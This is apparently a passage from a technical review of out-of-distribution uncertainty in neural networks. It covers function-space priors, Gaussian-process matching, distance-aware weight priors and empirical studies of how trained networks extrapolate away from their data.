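The designs measure distance from the data in different spaces, and this limits what each can promise about an unfamiliar input.

| Design | Where it measures distance | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic units, infinite width | Input to the layer | Prior mean and variance |
| Matérn or radial basis units, infinite width | Input to the layer | Prior mean, with variance going to zero |
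| Infinitely many ReLU features | Raw input, optionally also hidden layers | Equal class probabilities, unlimited variance |
| Classifier with density models | Raw input | Equal class probabilities |
| SNGP and DUE | Learned features, tied to the input by a constraint on the layers | Approximately the prior of the GP layer |
| GP on an intermediate layer | Learned features | Alarm |
| Distance-informed neural process | Learned features | No theorem |
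| Spline network with drainage | The network's inputs | Unlimited error bound |

A guarantee based on distance in the raw input space holds whatever the network has learned, but it may take effect too far from the data to matter. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two images of 28 by 28 pixels can be at most 28 units apart, which is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. In the example with cubic variance, confidence at that distance is still 57%.

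Most work on images uses learned features because they can reflect content better than pixels can. The guarantee of returning to the prior then applies only to inputs that the network maps far from its training features. SNGP's layer constraint does little to ensure that a network maps unfamiliar inputs this way if it is deep or reduces the dimension.

Even a method defined on the network's inputs can depend on earlier processing. In their face experiment, Ataei and colleagues first compressed each photograph to 100 numbers with principal component analysis, a technique that keeps the directions in which the images vary most. If a strange photograph differs from the training images only in other directions, the compression removes the difference before the spline network receives its input.

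## Training networks towards a chosen prior over functions

Users can control what a network predicts far from its data by changing the architecture, or by keeping an ordinary architecture and changing the training objective. In the second approach, they specify a prior over the functions the network can compute, called a function-space prior, and training pulls the predictions towards it.

The usual prior for a Bayesian network gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution. The resulting prior over functions depends on details unrelated to the problem, such as how the model is parameterized. For example, $f(x)=wx$ and $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ both represent every straight line through the origin, and with standard Gaussian weights, the slope has mean 0 and variance 1 in both models. But the probability that the slope exceeds 3 in absolute value is 0.27% with one weight and 2.0% with two.

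Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, argue that Gaussian priors on a network's weights constrain the function only weakly, so the network can generalise in unforeseen ways on unfamiliar inputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks of several sizes to the same 20 points from the curve $y=x^3$. The predictions changed drastically with network size when the prior was on the weights, but the larger networks all gave similar predictions when it was on the function itself.

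### Wide predictions at noisy inputs

Hafner and colleagues train the network to be uncertain at inputs they make up. Their method copies each training input and adds random noise, which often gives an input $\tilde x$ just outside the data. The user chooses a wide Gaussian $\tilde p$ as the desired prediction there, and training minimises

$$-\mathbb E\big[\ln p(y\mid x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)\big].$$

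The first term measures the fit to the real labels, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With its arguments in this order, it penalises overconfidence far more than caution. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, a prediction with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a divergence of 47, while one with a standard deviation of 10 gives 1.8.

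In the Bayesian version, the network has a Gaussian over its last layer's weights, and the penalty applies only to the epistemic uncertainty. Centring the target on a default value such as zero would pull the mean back to a prior mean. Hafner and colleagues instead centre it on the original input's label, so that the network is still trained to generalise. Their version therefore aims to produce a wide spread but not to return the mean to a prior value.

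They also don't sample distant inputs. They hypothesize that high uncertainty near the boundary of the data will spread to everything beyond it. This is plausible for the leaky ReLU networks they used, because with a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, the variance eventually grows with the square of distance along nearly every ray. But this growth also means that the uncertainty does not settle at the width the user chose.

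In a one-dimensional test, the network started with ten labels and chose which further ones to request, but only within two bands of inputs. The researchers evaluated it on inputs it had not seen. Over 20 runs, the test error of networks with the noisy-input penalty fell as labels were added, while networks without it overfitted early. The noise had a scale of 0.5 on a single input, so the noisy inputs covered much of the nearby gap. Noise covers much less of a space of images, because adding it to a photograph of a cat only makes the photograph grainy.

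### Matching a Gaussian process at sampled points

Sun and colleagues let the user state a full GP prior, including how smooth or periodic the function should be. They use variational inference, so training maximises the fit to the data minus the divergence between the network's distribution over functions, $q$, and the prior, $p$. They prove that this divergence equals the largest value (strictly, the supremum) that it takes over all finite sets of inputs:

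$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\sup_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X))\,\Vert\,p(f(X))\big).$$

Nobody can search every finite set, so each training step uses a small set of training inputs and random points. The random points usually come from a box that extends beyond each end of the data by half the data's range, so for data between 0 and 10 they fall between −5 and 15. The researchers also tried choosing the points where the mismatch was largest, but these tended to lie close to the training data, so nothing pushed the network to follow the prior elsewhere.

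One experiment used 20 noisy readings of a sine wave at inputs between −2 and 2, with the extra points sampled between −5 and 5. With a kernel that included a periodic part, the network continued the wave much as an exact GP did, though with slightly smaller uncertainty. The network had ReLU units and no periodic structure, so the extrapolation came from the prior.

The network's predictions must stop matching the GP's somewhere beyond the sampled box, because ReLU networks are eventually linear along each ray, whereas functions drawn from a GP with a periodic or decaying kernel are not.

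#### An infinite divergence

Sun and colleagues acknowledged that the divergence in their objective might be infinite. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, proved that it is infinite for essentially every network in common use. The proof applies only if the GP is non-degenerate, which excludes GPs built from finitely many basis functions, and if the network's output does not change too abruptly with its weights, which is true for both ReLU and S-shaped units.

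The cause is a mismatch in dimension. A network with 1,000 weights has only 1,000 degrees of freedom, so its values at 1,001 inputs lie on a thin surface, to which the GP gives a probability of zero. The same thing happens with just two numbers. Let $p$ be a standard Gaussian in the plane, and let $q$ have variance 1 in one direction and $\epsilon^2$ in the other. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\ln\frac1\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon^2-1}{2}.$$

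The penalty is 1.8 for $\epsilon=0.1$, 13.3 for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, and infinite when $q$ lies entirely on a line. An infinite penalty is the same for every network, so minimising it does not help to tell a good network from a bad one.

Burt and colleagues stress that their result concerns the objective. A model with finitely many weights can still approximate a GP well, as sums of random cosines do within a bounded region. The divergence can also be finite on a small set of inputs, which is why the method of Sun and colleagues can run. But the divergence on a small set underestimates the full divergence, so training may pull the network too weakly towards the prior.

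Burt and colleagues measured the effect using Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the full divergence is finite. On 40 points generated from a model with 20 features, every version that used small sets overfitted to some extent. Drawing a new random set at each step came closest to the true posterior. Adding Sun and colleagues' gradient estimator generally made the match worse.

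One way to keep the divergence finite is to build the prior from the same network as the posterior. Two distributions over the weights of one architecture give distributions over functions whose divergence is no larger than that between the weight distributions. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* and *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) both use this fact. However, the prior over functions then comes from a prior over weights. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, object that this brings back the original difficulty of choosing a prior over weights.

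#### Repairs that keep the Gaussian process

Cinquin and Bamler keep the GP prior and change the divergence. They treat the network as linear in its weights, which makes its distribution over functions Gaussian. They then add a small constant $\gamma$ to the variance of both this distribution and the prior in every direction. In the two-number example with $q$ flat on a line, the divergence is 4.1 with $\gamma=0.0001$ instead of infinite. The new divergence is finite for any pair of Gaussian distributions over functions, and it can be estimated from sampled inputs with a known error bound.

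Their theory covers a bounded region of inputs. They consider this a mild restriction, since a user can usually draw a boundary around the data and any point where the network might be used. But the objective excludes inputs outside the boundary, so training does nothing to make the network revert to the prior there.

*Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) describes another fix, by Tran and colleagues, which tunes the network's prior to match a GP before any data are used. Their method measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one distribution must be moved to become the other. This distance stays finite when one distribution is flat.

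Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid the divergence between distributions altogether. They first train a single network with a penalty on functions that are implausible under the GP. With prior mean $\mu$, prior covariance $\Sigma$ and a set $C$ of sampled inputs, which they call context points, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\,\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big)^\top\,\Sigma(C,C)^{-1}\,\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big).$$

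If the context points are many length scales apart and the prior variance is 1, the penalty is half the sum of the squared deviations from the prior mean, so it pulls each deviation towards zero. If the points are close together, the penalty also discourages neighbouring values from differing by more than the kernel makes likely. After training, the method linearises the network and uses a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty.

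On simple synthetic data, the mean returned to the prior mean of zero and the variance rose away from the data, while an ordinary network and a standard Laplace approximation stayed confident. The mean returned even with very few context points. Cinquin and colleagues also modelled carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using a kernel that Rasmussen and Williams had designed for that data. The mean squared error was 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the standard Laplace approximation and 35.7 for a GP. The GP had a much better likelihood, because all the networks underestimated the noise.

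The penalty provably underestimates the penalty over all inputs. The uncertainty is also limited, because linearising keeps only the part of the GP prior that the trained network's features can express. That part has no variance where the features cannot vary, so the uncertainty cannot return to a prior level there.

### Where the sampled points come from

*Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) argues that when extra points are sampled far from the data, the problem of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs reduces to choosing a meaningful prior. Image experiments by Cinquin and colleagues suggest that the choice of points matters at least as much. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), using either random pixels or images of handwritten Japanese characters as context points. The table shows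 how accurately a single threshold on the uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace, Japanese characters as context | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| FSP-Laplace, random pixels as context | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Standard Laplace approximation | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 88.9% | 79.4% |

With random pixels as context images, the function-space prior barely improved on an ordinary network. The network, GP prior and training method were the same in the first two rows, so the gain came from context images that resembled real ones.

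Random pixels are a poor sample because they almost never look like a picture of anything. Images of digits, for example, are mostly black, but the probability that at least 80% of the pixels in a random 28-by-28 image are darker than mid-grey is below $10^{-65}$. Training on random images can make the network's predictions uncertain on static while leaving those on photographs, drawings and foreign scripts unchanged.

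Imposing a prior at sampled points constrains the network only at those points and wherever the network generalizes from them. In one or two dimensions, points sampled at random from a box can cover every input that is likely to come up. With images, the user has to guess which unfamiliar inputs will come up, and the dangerous ones are mostly those that nobody thought to sample.

### Weight priors that widen with distance

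Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, go back to a prior on the weights but let it depend on the input. For a prediction at $x_*$, every weight has prior standard deviation

$$\sigma_0+e^{\phi}\,\min_i\lVert h(x_*)-h(x_i)\rVert,$$

where $h$ gives the features in the trained network's last hidden layer and the $x_i$ are the training inputs. The distance is zero at the training inputs, so training gives the same posterior as usual. The prior widens only at prediction time, and a reweighting technique called importance sampling avoids a new fit for every input. The user sets $\phi$ afterwards, to get a desired level of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

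The formula applies at every input, sampled or not. But an unfamiliar image with familiar features gets no extra uncertainty, so the method is vulnerable to feature collapse.

A wider prior also does little for weights that the data have already fixed. Take the Bayesian straight line from the beginning, with observations at $x=1$, 2 and 2 and noise variance 1. At an input where the prior standard deviation of the slope has grown from 1 to 10, the posterior variance of the slope is

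$$\frac{1}{9+1/100}=0.111,$$

compared with 0.100 before. The prior variance has grown a hundredfold, so the ratio of posterior to prior variance has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. The posterior mean has moved slightly further from the prior mean, towards the plain least-squares fit. By the definition of prior reversion, the model is further from its prior than it was.

Large networks usually have many combinations of weights that the data barely constrain. The posterior variance of these combinations grows with the prior variance, which produces the added uncertainty. Detommaso and colleagues want uncertainty to grow away from the data, and the method can achieve this without the predictions returning to any fixed prior.

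### Fitting random functions

A different approach measures uncertainty without sampling any points outside the data. It draws a random function $f$ from the prior, typically a network with random weights, and trains a second network $h_f$ to copy $f$ at the training inputs, without using the real labels. The error of the copy at a new input serves as the uncertainty. This error should be small near the data but can be large far away, where $h_f$ was not trained to match $f$.

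Kamil Ciosek and colleagues proved in 2020 that this estimate is conservative. If $f$ is a draw from a Gaussian process and $v_{\mathcal D}$ is that process's posterior variance, then at every input

$$\mathbb E_f\big[(f(x_*)-h_f(x_*))^2\big]\ge v_{\mathcal D}(x_*).$$

The best prediction of $f(x_*)$ from only the values of $f$ at the training inputs is the GP's posterior mean, and its average squared error is the posterior variance. Any other predictor, including any trained network, has at least as large an average squared error. A GP's posterior variance depends on the training inputs but not on the values observed there, so it is the same for the random functions as for the real data. If the real labels are noisy, the same noise has to be added to the values that the second network copies.

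The bound holds for any architecture of the second network, however well it was trained, as long as the network learns about $f$ only through $f$'s values at the training inputs and the random functions come from the same GP prior that the Bayesian answer uses. Random networks of finite width meet the second condition only approximately.

The inequality also describes an average over many random functions. If the error is Gaussian with mean zero, the squared error for a single function has a 25% chance of being less than a tenth of its expected value. For the mean squared error over ten independent functions, the chance is about 0.02%.

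The estimate can be too large. Suppose the GP has a squared exponential kernel with variance 1, there is one training input, and the second network predicts the training value at that input everywhere. One length scale away from the input, the estimate is 0.79, while the posterior variance is 0.63. Far away, the estimate is 2, twice the prior variance. If the second network's predictions instead continued along a sloping line, the estimate would grow without limit.

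The strength of the lower bound depends on the prior. For an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, the posterior variance is zero along the ray from the origin through the input of a noise-free observation, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. A GP with a decaying kernel would guarantee that, far from the data, the average variance estimate is at least close to the full prior variance.

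### Shifting a wide network to a chosen prior mean

A very wide network trained by gradient descent matches a noise-free GP with the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$. The GP's prior mean is the network's random starting function, which few people would choose. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) make both the noise and the prior mean adjustable in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*.

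For the noise, they add $\frac\beta2\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$ to the squared-error loss, which keeps the weights $w$ close to their starting values $w_0$. Earlier researchers had used this regulariser on the assumption that wide networks still train almost like linear models with it, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that they do. For the prior mean, they subtract the starting function and add the user's choice $m$:

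$$\tilde f(x)=f(x,w)-f(x,w_0)+m(x).$$

Before training, $\tilde f$ equals $m$ everywhere. After training, in the infinite-width limit, it equals

$$m(x)+\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}\big(\mathbf y-m(X)\big),$$

which is the exact posterior mean for prior mean $m$ and noise variance $\beta$. A single training run is enough, at the cost of storing the initial weights alongside the trained ones. In one experiment, the researchers used a network trained on a related task as the prior mean for a new one. This lowered the test error, most of all with 20 or fewer training points.

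The method does not provide a variance. In the limit, every random start leads to the same shifted network, so the spread across repeated runs is zero. Without the shift, the runs differ, but their spread is not a Bayesian posterior variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues leave computing the posterior covariance to other algorithms.

Even the mean need not return to $m$ far from the data, because the user chooses the prior mean but the architecture determines the kernel. Suppose $m=1$, $\beta=0.1$, and there is a single reading of 2, taken one unit from the origin, where the tangent kernel equals 1. In a ReLU network without biases, the kernel between that point and another on the same ray from the origin grows in proportion to the other point's distance from the origin. The prediction at distance $d$ along the ray is then about $1+0.91d$, which moves away from the prior mean as $d$ increases.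 The proofs require smoother units than the ReLU, such as the softplus, which behaves almost identically to the ReLU for large inputs.

For finite-width networks, the theorem bounds the gap between the trained network and its linear approximation only at inputs within one unit of the origin. The experiments measured this gap at held-out points from the same source as the training data. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues suggest that future work could train networks to match GPs with squared exponential or Matérn kernels, which would supply the missing decay of covariance with distance.

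### Networks trained on synthetic datasets

Prior-data fitted networks learn the whole procedure of Bayesian prediction. *Position* (2025), which credits the method to Müller and colleagues, describes how these networks are trained and used. The developer draws many synthetic datasets from a prior, for instance by sampling functions from a GP and evaluating them at random inputs. For each dataset, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) receives some of the labelled examples and learns to predict the labels of the others. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network can take a real dataset and a new input and output a predictive distribution in one pass.

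With $q$ for the network's prediction and $p$ for the exact Bayesian one, the average training loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[-\ln q(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\mathcal D)\,\Vert\,q(\cdot\mid x,\mathcal D)\big)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The loss is therefore smallest when the two match on all the synthetic problems. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that this moves the computation for inference into one round of pretraining, after which the network can be used on any number of datasets. It lists Bayesian optimisation, tabular data and causal inference among the uses so far.

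Training on the synthetic problems can teach the network to return to the prior far from data. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the GP has a length scale of 0.05, many datasets with only a few examples will leave some new inputs several length scales from all of them. The correct prediction there is close to the prior, and the network loses accuracy if it predicts anything else. A prior-data fitted network trains on millions of arrangements of near and far inputs, whereas methods that sample points around one fixed dataset train on only one.

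The loss is averaged only over the inputs and datasets that the developer generates. If every synthetic input lies between 0 and 1, the loss is the same whether the network returns to the prior at an input of 5 or makes a confident guess there. With a GP prior, this behavior is easy to test by comparing the network's prediction at 5 with the exact posterior.

Rescaling the inputs only partly solves the problem. Dividing them all by 5 brings the new input back into range, but also squeezes the data into the interval from 0 to 0.2 and shortens the length scale from 0.05 to 0.01. The network was trained on such problems only if its prior included length scales that short.

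## Experiments on how trained networks behave away from their data

A network can be overconfident far from its data because its prior is bad, or because its training only approximates Bayesian inference. On small problems, researchers can compute the posterior exactly or almost exactly, so any remaining overconfidence must come from the prior.

### Two clusters and two rings

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two round clusters in the plane, centred on $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. They treated the task as regression, so that the GP calculation was exact, and changed only the kernel. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, the posterior standard deviation was low at the clusters and high elsewhere, including in the gap, whose midpoint is 2.8 length scales from either centre. The kernel of an infinitely wide cosine network gave almost the same result. With the kernel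 of a two-layer ReLU network, the uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay. With the kernel of a radial basis function network, it rose outside the clusters but fell towards the edges of the plot, as the prior variance does.

All the architectures predicted the training labels well, so comparing them only on inputs similar to the training data would have given no reason to prefer one to another.

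Finite networks require sampling, and the researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the near-exact method mentioned earlier. An earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), compared ReLU networks of width 5 and 100 with an infinite-width network. Even at these moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network. The infinite-width results therefore seem to be a fair guide to finite networks, at least with two inputs.

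A harder dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings, with nothing in the centre or between the rings. Of the models tried on it, only the squared exponential kernel and the radial basis function network gave high uncertainty in both empty regions. In a classification version of the two-cluster test, the sampled ReLU networks made similar predictions in places without data, while the predictions of the cosine and radial basis function networks still varied. This comparison is less reliable because the ReLU network had 5 hidden units and the others had 100 and 500.

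The variance formula helps to explain why the squared exponential kernel does so well. With $\beta_i$ for coefficients that depend on the new input and the training inputs,

$$v_{\mathcal D}(x_*)=\sigma_f^2-\sum_i\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i).$$

The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common inputs are at each place by adding up bumps centered on the data points. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the uncertainty, loosely, as a constant minus the data density. The coefficients can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With length scale 1 and noise-free readings at 0 and 1, the reading at 0 has a coefficient of −0.37 for a prediction at 2. The analogy also requires a constant prior variance and a covariance that falls with distance, and the ReLU kernel has neither.

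### The same kernels on images

Exact inference on images gave less clear results. D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and trained a GP on 1,000 images from one pair at a time. They tested how well its standard deviation separated new images of that pair from the other digits and from pictures of clothing. Each score below is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

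| Kernel | Test accuracy | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function, one layer | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Cosine, weight variance 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
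| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The kernels that followed the data in the plane have no clear advantage here. For other digits, the kernels' scores differ by much less than the spread between digit pairs, about 0.06. For clothing, the ReLU and error-function kernels score best. The researchers attribute this to the distance measure. Measured pixel by pixel, some unfamiliar images are closer to a training image than some genuine test digits are. A short length scale therefore makes real digits look unfamiliar, while a long one makes some clothing look familiar.

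A model can score high in this test without returning to the prior. The cosine kernel with weight variance 1 has a length scale of 28, which is the largest distance between two such images with pixel values from 0 to 1, so no image is more than one length scale from the data. The kernel still scored 0.993 on clothing, because the score depends only on whether unfamiliar images rank above familiar ones.

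The ReLU kernel scored well but also behaved oddly. The researchers searched flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images for the point of lowest uncertainty, and the image at that point barely looked like a digit. One real test digit had a much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. They therefore suggest testing a model in reverse, by sampling inputs for which it is certain and checking whether they look like the training data, because adding more unfamiliar test sets can never cover everything outside that data.

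They also object to the common practice of judging an approximation to Bayes' rule by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. If the exact posterior detects these inputs poorly on some problem, a better approximation to it may score worse.

### Weights that stay at their prior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to much larger networks, including residual networks for CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions worked better than ordinary training on test images like the training data, but surprisingly badly on corrupted images. Their second paper that year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explains why.

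In nearly every training image of a handwritten digit, the corner pixels are black, with value zero. A weight that multiplies a zero pixel has no effect on the training loss, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If a new image has specks in the corners, these weights affect the calculation, and each sampled network adds a different random amount to it.

Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 in the new image, and their weights have a prior variance of 1. The input to each first-layer unit then gains noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{100\times0.25}=5$. A ReLU unit that receives −1 from the other pixels would output zero without the noise, but outputs 1.5 on average with it. Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove this disturbance, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and keeps positive ones.

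The same problem affects any weighted sum of pixels that is zero for every training image. Adding a multiple of that sum's coefficients to a unit's weights changes none of the training predictions. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the posterior along the direction of those coefficients is exactly the prior.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids this problem. Only the penalty acts on a corner pixel's weight, so the weight shrinks towards zero and the pixel has almost no effect on the network's output.

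Weights can therefore be at their prior without the predictions being at theirs. In the noisy image, the weights on the corner pixels are random while the others still fit the training digits, so the resulting function is neither the one the network learned nor a draw from its prior over functions. Returning to the prior would not help much here either, since a few specks in the corner do not change which digit someone wrote.

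Ignoring an input that had never mattered is correct here, but it was dangerous in the earlier example of the overheating pump. If an input never varies in the training data, the two cases can't be told apart from the data alone, so the distinction has to be built into the prior. Izmailov and colleagues propose priors for this purpose. D'Angelo and Henning describe these priors as encoding how the network should generalise in the directions of the shift.

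### Six methods on the same synthetic data

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six classification methods on data with known class probabilities. Each point had a random direction and distance from the origin, and one class tended to lie further out than the other. The average distances for the two classes were 10 and 18 in one dataset and 6 and 12 in a second. The training sets had between 250 and 10,000 points. The researchers then tested the methods at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, well outside the training data.

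Four of the methods used ReLU networks: an ordinary ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble with a "conflictual" loss, and evidential deep learning. The conflictual loss is designed to make uncertainty fall as data accumulate. In evidential deep learning, a single network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. The other two methods were a GP classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of the inputs as well as the labels. Uncertainty was measured as the standard deviation of the estimated class probability.

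All six were fairly well calibrated where there was plenty of data, but their predictions differed sharply far from it. The last column is for a third dataset, in which the two classes had identical distributions, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere.

| Method | Far from the data, first two datasets | Far from the data, identical classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Probability near 1, uncertainty usually near 0 | Probability varied with settings and direction |
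| Ensemble with conflictual loss | Probability near 1, uncertainty near 0 | Probability varied with settings and direction |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Probability near 1, uncertainty near 0 | Probability varied with settings and direction |
| Evidential deep learning | Probability near 1, or noisy around 0.9 | Probability 0.5 with some settings, uncertainty near 0 |
| Gaussian process | Probability near 0.5, high uncertainty | Probability 0.5, uncertainty near 0 with more data |
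| Dirichlet process mixture | High uncertainty, probability moving from 0.5 towards 1 with more data | Probability near 0.5, uncertainty near 0.29 |

The networks' certainty on the first two datasets happened to be correct, because the more widely spread class increasingly dominates with distance. Beyond 80, the chance that a point belongs to the other class is below one in ten million. Grefsrud and colleagues note that in the outer part of the second dataset, the networks matched the true frequencies almost perfectly, while the GP and the mixture model were too cautious. The networks had only extended the trend in the data. When the classes were identical, there was no trend to extend, but the ensembles and dropout still gave widely varying probabilities.

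A search over network sizes and training settings found no reliable way to prevent extreme predictions far from the data. Some ReLU networks made less extreme predictions there, but they also fit the familiar data poorly. Replacing the ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent raised uncertainty away from the data without hurting accuracy on some datasets, but not all.

The GP failed on the third dataset because its prior was fitted to the data. Labels that look like coin tosses are best explained by a hidden function that is zero everywhere, so the fitted prior variance approached zero as the dataset grew. The GP still returned to its prior far from the data, but that prior now had almost no uncertainty. On the first two datasets, the GP's uncertainty far from the data also fell as the dataset grew, again because the fitted variance shrank.

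Grefsrud and colleagues point to a conflict between calibration and caution that exists even without a network. Suppose $s$ of $N$ observations belong to class 1, and a symmetric beta prior on the class frequency has strength $\alpha$. The Bayesian estimate is

$$\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}.$$

The estimate's average over repeated samples equals the true frequency only if $\alpha=0$, but after a single observation of class 1, this setting gives that class a probability of 1 with no uncertainty. With $\alpha=1$, the estimate is 1/2 with no observations and 2/3 after that one. Far from their data, the networks behave as if $\alpha$ were zero, although the researchers warn against taking this interpretation too literally or generalising from three simple datasets.

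### The last layer or the whole network

Studies of ReLU networks with a Gaussian only over the last layer's weights do not show whether the earlier layers would add useful uncertainty. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested this on trained networks in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*. They linearized each network around its trained weights, first with respect to all the weights and then with respect to only the last layer's. A Gaussian prior on the weights turns either version into a GP. The full version's kernel is the neural tangent kernel of the finite network, and the last-layer version's kernel is the dot product of the features entering the final layer.

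Both versions were distance-aware on a one-dimensional curve with a gap in the data and on three clusters in the plane. Neither result shows a return to a fixed prior, because the prior mean in these models is the trained network itself. The mean prediction therefore still follows that network's extrapolation far from the data, and only the variance can indicate that a prediction is unreliable. If the hidden units are ReLUs, the ratio of posterior to prior variance also approaches a constant along each ray, as in the earlier Laplace example.

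On nine standard regression datasets, the last-layer version had the better average likelihood on seven, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. The researchers also trained image classifiers on four datasets, the largest being ImageNet, and tested whether the variance separated correct predictions from errors and from unfamiliar images. The two versions did this about equally well. Ensembles did best where the researchers ran them, but running them on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

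Wilson and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Over five runs, the probability that a wrong answer had a higher variance than a right one was 0.842 (standard deviation 0.015) for the full version and 0.823 (standard deviation 0.025) for the last-layer version. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and needed 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71. All the answers were about film reviews, so this test does not measure behaviour on unfamiliar text.

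Adding the earlier layers by linearising all the weights gained little in these experiments. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. Linearising all the weights still starts from one trained network, so it cannot represent a network that learned quite different features. Wilson and colleagues themselves cite a contrary argument by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues that last-layer methods miss uncertainty from earlier layers.

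The last-layer and full-kernel versions can also differ in principle under feature collapse, where an unfamiliar image has the same final features as a familiar one. The last-layer variance is then identical for both images, but the full kernel also includes terms from the earlier layers and may separate them. This made little practical difference on the image datasets in the study.

### Drifting towards a constant

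In the experiments described so far, ordinary networks mostly extended whatever trend they had learned. With images and text, they often behave more like a model returning to its prior. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tend to drift towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become less like the training data. This solution is the best single prediction when the input is ignored.

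That constant depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the frequency of each label in the training set. For squared error, it is the average label. If a network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation, the constant mean is the average label and the constant standard deviation is the overall spread of the labels. The predictions therefore drift towards an average of the data, as in kriging, rather than towards a prior.

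The experiments covered 8 datasets and these three losses. Most of the networks were convolutional and processed images, and one was DistilBERT, a small transformer for text. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of ImageNet objects, skin photographs from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

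As this score rose, the average distance between the predictions and the constant fell, fairly consistently across losses and architectures. In the networks that predicted a standard deviation, that standard deviation grew on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the explanation that all the outputs shrink towards zero. A classifier with balanced classes could not have shown this, because shrinking its outputs towards zero would also move its predictions towards the constant.

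The result for text is weaker evidence than the results for images. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average prediction towards the constant. The measurements are also averages over whole test sets, and an average can move towards the constant while the network stays confident about many inputs.

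#### Why features shrink

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to layers responding more weakly to unfamiliar inputs. Training adapts each layer's weights to the features of familiar inputs, and these features mostly lie in a few directions. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, to which the next layer hardly responds. The signal therefore weakens from layer to layer, until the output depends mainly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

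This can happen within a few layers. Suppose a network scores one of two classes 5 higher than the other on a familiar image, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. If each of five layers passes on only 70% as much signal from an unfamiliar image as from the familiar one, and the biases favour neither class, the gap falls to $5\times0.7^5=0.84$ and the confidence to 70%.

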